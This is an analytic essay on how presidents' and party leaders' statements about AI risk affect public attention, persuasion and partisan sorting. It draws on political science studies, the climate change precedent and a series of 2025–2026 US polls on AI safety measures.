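Leaders often addressed their statements about AI to companies or foreign governments, but voters heard them too. A leader can persuade voters to support a safety measure, which gives legislators a reason to pass it. But if voters learn only which party the measure is associated with, it may become harder to pass than if the leader had said nothing. Political scientists have studied both effects, mostly in the United States and on issues older than AI.

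### How presidents draw attention to a subject

Kingdon's interviewees believed that presidents had great influence over the agenda. In 1995 Jeffrey Cohen tested whether presidents also influence which problems concern the public. He measured how much attention State of the Union addresses from 1953 to 1989 gave to economic, foreign and civil rights policy, and compared this with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Using time-series regression, he found that public concern about each subject rose after presidents gave it more attention, even after he allowed for earlier levels of concern and actual conditions in the country.

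Presidents seemed to raise public concern about a policy area merely by mentioning it, without arguing a case. Popular presidents had no more influence than unpopular ones, and the effect faded within a year except in foreign policy. If this carries over to AI, a president who wants people to worry about loss of control only has to mention it, but has to keep doing so. Even a dismissal might raise concern. When Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, he also made many people aware that others believed it was real.

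An annual speech is a poor guide to who influenced whom, though. A president who talks about crime after months of alarming headlines may get credit for concern that the headlines caused. *Who Influences Whom?* (Edwards and Wood, 1999) tracked how much attention the president, Congress and the mass media paid to crime, education, health care, US–Soviet relations and the Arab–Israeli conflict. Presidents mostly reacted to events and to changes in media coverage. On domestic issues, influence ran in both directions, which gave presidents some chance to focus others' attention on their major initiatives. The scare over Mythos looks like another case of officials reacting to events, since they began to talk about dangerous models because a company had built one.

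Popularity seems to matter more in Congress than among the public. *Popular Presidents Can Affect Congressional Attention, for a Little While* (Lovett, Bevan and Baumgartner, 2015) also used State of the Union addresses, and found that popular presidents could shift Congress's attention to the topics they stressed most, but unpopular presidents could not. The effect was short-lived, and it was weaker under divided government, when the other party controls at least one house of Congress.

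### Why attention is not persuasion

In his 2003 book *On Deaf Ears*, George Edwards compared polls from before and after presidents campaigned for their policies and found that opinion seldom moved in their favour. Ronald Reagan, whom admirers called the Great Communicator, spoke many times in favour of aid to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua without winning over most Americans. Bill Clinton presented his health plan on national television in September 1993, and within a year it had lost much of its support. Peake and Eshbaugh-Soha list the book among several works that also cast doubt on how easily presidents can set agendas through speeches.

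A president can get people thinking about AI just by being heard. Changing their view of what the government should do is harder because they have to believe him, and many already have an opinion, dislike him or will hear his opponents' reply the same evening. A statement can even draw attention to a problem while turning people against the president's position on it. For example, someone who had never thought about AI takeover might hear Trump call it a hoax, read about it and decide that he is wrong.

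Edwards's finding is limited because national opinion can stay flat overall even when the president's supporters move towards his position and his opponents move away from it. People may also be easier to persuade about AI than about health care, because they have had less time to form opinions about AI.

### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people do not have time to study AI policy, so they may rely on elite cues, which are signals from prominent politicians, to form a view. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that when leading politicians of both parties agree, people who follow politics come to agree with them. When the leaders disagree, he argued, these same people split by party, because they are the most likely to know what their own side thinks.

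Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested the power of such cues in a survey experiment published in 2019. Because Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, they could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Republicans tended to follow him in either direction. This is compatible with Edwards's findings, because respondents got no argument from Trump and only his own supporters had much reason to follow him.

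Climate change is the example that people worried about AI most often want to avoid repeating. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Four years later he signed the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate approved within months. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones such as China. That December Al Gore, Clinton's vice president, flew to Kyoto to help conclude such a treaty.

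In Gallup's polls of the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. Between those polls, George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty, and Al Gore ran for president and made a famous film about the climate. Robert Brulle and colleagues studied the years 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and votes, along with the state of the economy, explained changes in public concern far better than extreme weather did.

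Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that news coverage of climate change contained many more cues from Democrats than from Republicans, and that Republican voters became more sceptical partly in reaction to the Democrats. If they are right, Republican politicians who denied the science were not the only cause of the split, and Gore may have reduced Republican support for climate policy while trying to build support for it.

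In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) cite climate change and Covid-19 as warnings of how politicisation can harm a society's response. They mainly discuss the dispute between researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study loss of control. But their worry about "ideological sorting", in which opinions cluster into mutually exclusive camps, also applies to political parties. Sorting leaves fewer people who can vouch for an idea to an audience that wouldn't expect them to support it.

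The comparison between climate change and AI fails in several places. Climate policy threatens the main product of the fossil fuel industry, which largely fought it, whereas AI companies disagree with one another and some ask for rules. Climate scientists could point to a measured rise in temperature and a broad consensus on its cause, but AI researchers have no such measurement of the risk of takeover and disagree widely about its size. This could make leaders' cues more powerful, because people have less else to go on. On the other hand, people who have used AI, or who think it will take their job, can form opinions about it without a politician's help. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they had used AI to research something, up from 37% in April 2025.

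### Who leads the debate on AI

Cues matter only if politicians give them, and in some countries they have said little about AI. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion articles that mentioned AI. Of the 318 they found, 74 were really about AI. Politicians wrote 14 of those, academics 31, people in business 15, and campaign groups and mixed teams the rest. Coders then decided whether each article's main argument concerned a concrete short-term risk, a long-term risk such as extinction, or no risk.

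Eleven articles were about long-term risk, and politicians wrote none of them. Most of the politicians' articles made no argument about risk. The academics were divided by field, with mathematicians, economists and philosophers writing most of the articles on long-term risk and computer scientists writing none. One mathematician wrote four. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics rather than politicians were leading the debate, which they regard as a change in a country where parties have traditionally shaped opinion. They cite an older Swedish finding that voters followed their party's representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s.

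The sample is small, and the three coders divided the articles among themselves, so another reader might have classified some of them differently. Counting newspaper opinion pieces may also understate politicians' role, because a minister who wants to influence AI policy can give a speech or propose a law instead. The data end a week before the Bletchley Park summit, so they cover a period when few politicians anywhere said much about extinction. Still, the study suggests that a public debate about AI risk can start without a politician.

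### The missing experiment

The best way to measure how a politician's endorsement affects support for an AI policy would be a survey experiment that varies the endorser. A researcher could describe a law on pre-release testing to several thousand people, tell a random third that Trump supports it and another third that Bernie Sanders does, and name nobody to the rest. Comparing the groups would show the effect of each name. There seems to be no good published experiment of this kind on AI safety measures, which is surprising given how cheap it would be.

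The closest available studies addressed other questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) randomly assigned Americans to learn about deceptive uses of AI by candidates of one party or the other. Their opinion of the party did not fall significantly, but they became more supportive of regulating AI, and even of banning its development. However, the experiment linked a party to misconduct rather than to a policy. In a December 2025 survey, the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) told 747 Democrats that a bill to stop states from regulating AI came mainly from Trump and some Republicans, then asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. Of these, 71% said oppose. The survey cannot show how much of that was due to Trump's name, because the group did not ask similar Democrats the same question without mentioning him.

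### What Americans said in 2025 and 2026

For most of 2025, party made little difference to how worried Americans were about AI. The academics who ran an April 2025 poll report in the Cobb County Courier (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*) that 56% feared AI would threaten the future of humanity, and that worry was similar in both parties. In October, a study by Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. In December, eight in ten voters told Fox News that they preferred a careful approach to AI, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

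Polls in 2026 found larger differences between parties on some questions, but not all. In June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, with hardly any difference between parties. The gap between parties was wider for a government-run "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. An advocacy group can choose questions that favor its position, and few people would probably oppose an off switch.

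Three polls followed the public argument of mid-September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people thought the risks were. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on the pace of development. In the week after the White House accord, Reuters/Ipsos polled registered voters about regulation.

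| Date (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 June | The most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| June | The government should formally review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | Star-Telegram |
| 18–21 September | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| 24–28 September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | Labow |
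| 30 September–5 October | The government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | Reuters/Ipsos |

The gap between the parties depends on what pollsters ask. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with Democrats and Republicans about equally likely to say so. But the parties differed by 22 points on whether AI was moving too fast. No prominent politician argues against human control, while Trump had just publicly rejected a slowdown, so Democrats and Republicans may be dividing on the questions where their leaders have told them to.

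But Republicans are often warier of regulation whatever the subject. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, Republicans were already significantly less supportive than Democrats of regulating AI in general, though they had moved towards regulation by the second survey, after ChatGPT came out. So at least some of the gap predates anything Trump or Vance said about AI takeover.

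Mentioning China in a poll question makes a large difference to the answers. In May 2026 Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked whether it was more important to make AI safe, even if China then developed it faster, or to beat China with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that in another Politico poll, in September, 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. The Fox News question had also mentioned China, but only as a reason to hurry, not as a country that might get ahead if the US was careful. A leader who keeps warning that China could get ahead may weaken support for a slowdown more than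 one who denies the danger of AI.

Even so, Trump had not persuaded his own party. About ten days after he called the concern a hoax, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks seriously enough. This fits Edwards's view of persuasion quite well. However, none of these surveys had asked the same people before his remark, so they could have missed some Republicans who changed their minds.

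Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, published the same week, found a significant Democratic advantage. The way each pollster offered the choice may explain the difference, since people who distrust both parties may still lean towards one if they have to pick. People can also hold strong opinions about AI without voting on it. Daniel Kokotajlo said in the report on the Reuters/Ipsos poll that AI was not most Americans' main concern, and that it shouldn't be.

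### Before and after September 2026

In the June poll, Democrats were 12 points more favourable than Republicans to reviewing models before release. In October, they were 19 points more favourable to stricter regulation. The wider gap does not prove that the September statements divided the parties, because the pollsters asked about different policies and surveyed different groups of voters. The margin of error for one party's supporters is also larger than the 4.2 points for the June sample as a whole.

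Repeated poll questions are better evidence. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, the figure was 53%. So the large rise came before Mythos, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Trump's posts, and opinion on this question hardly changed afterwards. But the question is about daily life, so people could have become more afraid of AI takeover without changing their answer.

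The September poll did ask about that fear, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked what AI companies should do, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose to slow down. These figures are high, but there are no earlier ones from the same poll to compare them with. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%), a ranking closer to Vance's view of the danger than to Coxon's.

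In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals and conservatives are ideological groups rather than parties, but they overlap heavily with the parties.

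Nearly all of the change was among liberals, while conservatives barely moved. This looks more like the pattern Merkley and Stecula found for climate change, with the parties reversed, in which people react against the other side's leaders. If Trump and Vance had mainly been talking their own supporters out of worrying, one would expect conservatives' concern to have fallen. Liberals may have grown more suspicious of AI because they associated it with Trump and the technology executives around him. But they may also have read more about AI or worried more about its effect on jobs, and two readings three years apart cannot separate these explanations, let alone isolate the effect of one month of statements.

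The Reuters/Ipsos poll repeated a question on whether the military should use AI to choose targets. Opposition rose from 49% in August 2025 to 57% in October 2026. That period included a papal encyclical on the subject, a war with Iran and most of the other events that might have changed people's minds about AI.

Even perfect before-and-after polls could not easily separate the effects of September's warnings and dismissals, which came within days of each other. If the warnings raised concern and the dismissals lowered it, overall concern could have stayed flat despite two large changes. Pollsters would have needed to interview the same people shortly before and after a single statement, and to know which of them had heard it. Without such interviews, timing can rule out some claims, such as that Trump's posts caused a rise in concern that had already happened by March, but it cannot show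 that his posts had no effect.

### One champion, several, or none

People who want safety measures disagree about whether to court a prominent politician. The case for doing so is that only people in office can introduce a bill, sign an order or open negotiations with China, and a Republican president will decide what to sign until January 2029. A president's passing mention may be enough to raise public concern. A Republican champion would also give cues to the voters who are less convinced, and their endorsement would be more unexpected than a Democrat's.

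Opponents reply that the cause would then be tied to one faction. Voters who dislike the champion may turn against the measure, as Republicans seem to have done with Gore. The champion's own party can also start taking the cause's advocates for granted, because they can no longer turn to the other party. Politicians also change their minds. In 2008 Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, appeared in an advertisement with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi to call for action on climate change. Three years later, while running for president, he called the appearance probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years. Anyone who had relied on Vance because he had read *AI 2027* would have been similarly disappointed by September 2026.

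When advocates avoid politicians, a popular measure can go without action for years. Sweden got binding rules even though its politicians wrote little about AI risk, but it is a weak counterexample because the rules came from the European Union. American advocates have no such body above Congress, though they can turn to state legislatures.

The evidence favours having several sponsors with opposing politics. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a federal testing programme. Voters of either party could see that someone from their own side supported it. The bill has not become law, and two senators have much less power than a president, so this approach gives up some access to power to reduce the risk of a party split. That looks like a good trade while most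 Republicans still favour stricter rules, but a worse one if a crisis suddenly makes it possible to get the president's signature.

Sanders and Steve Bannon, who are far apart politically, have both called on the federal government to act. Their agreement may not reassure moderates of either party, who could take it as a sign that only the extremes are worried. Advocates may not be able to keep AI out of party politics in any case. By the time Politico reported its May poll, super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had entered the midterm campaigns on both sides of the issue.
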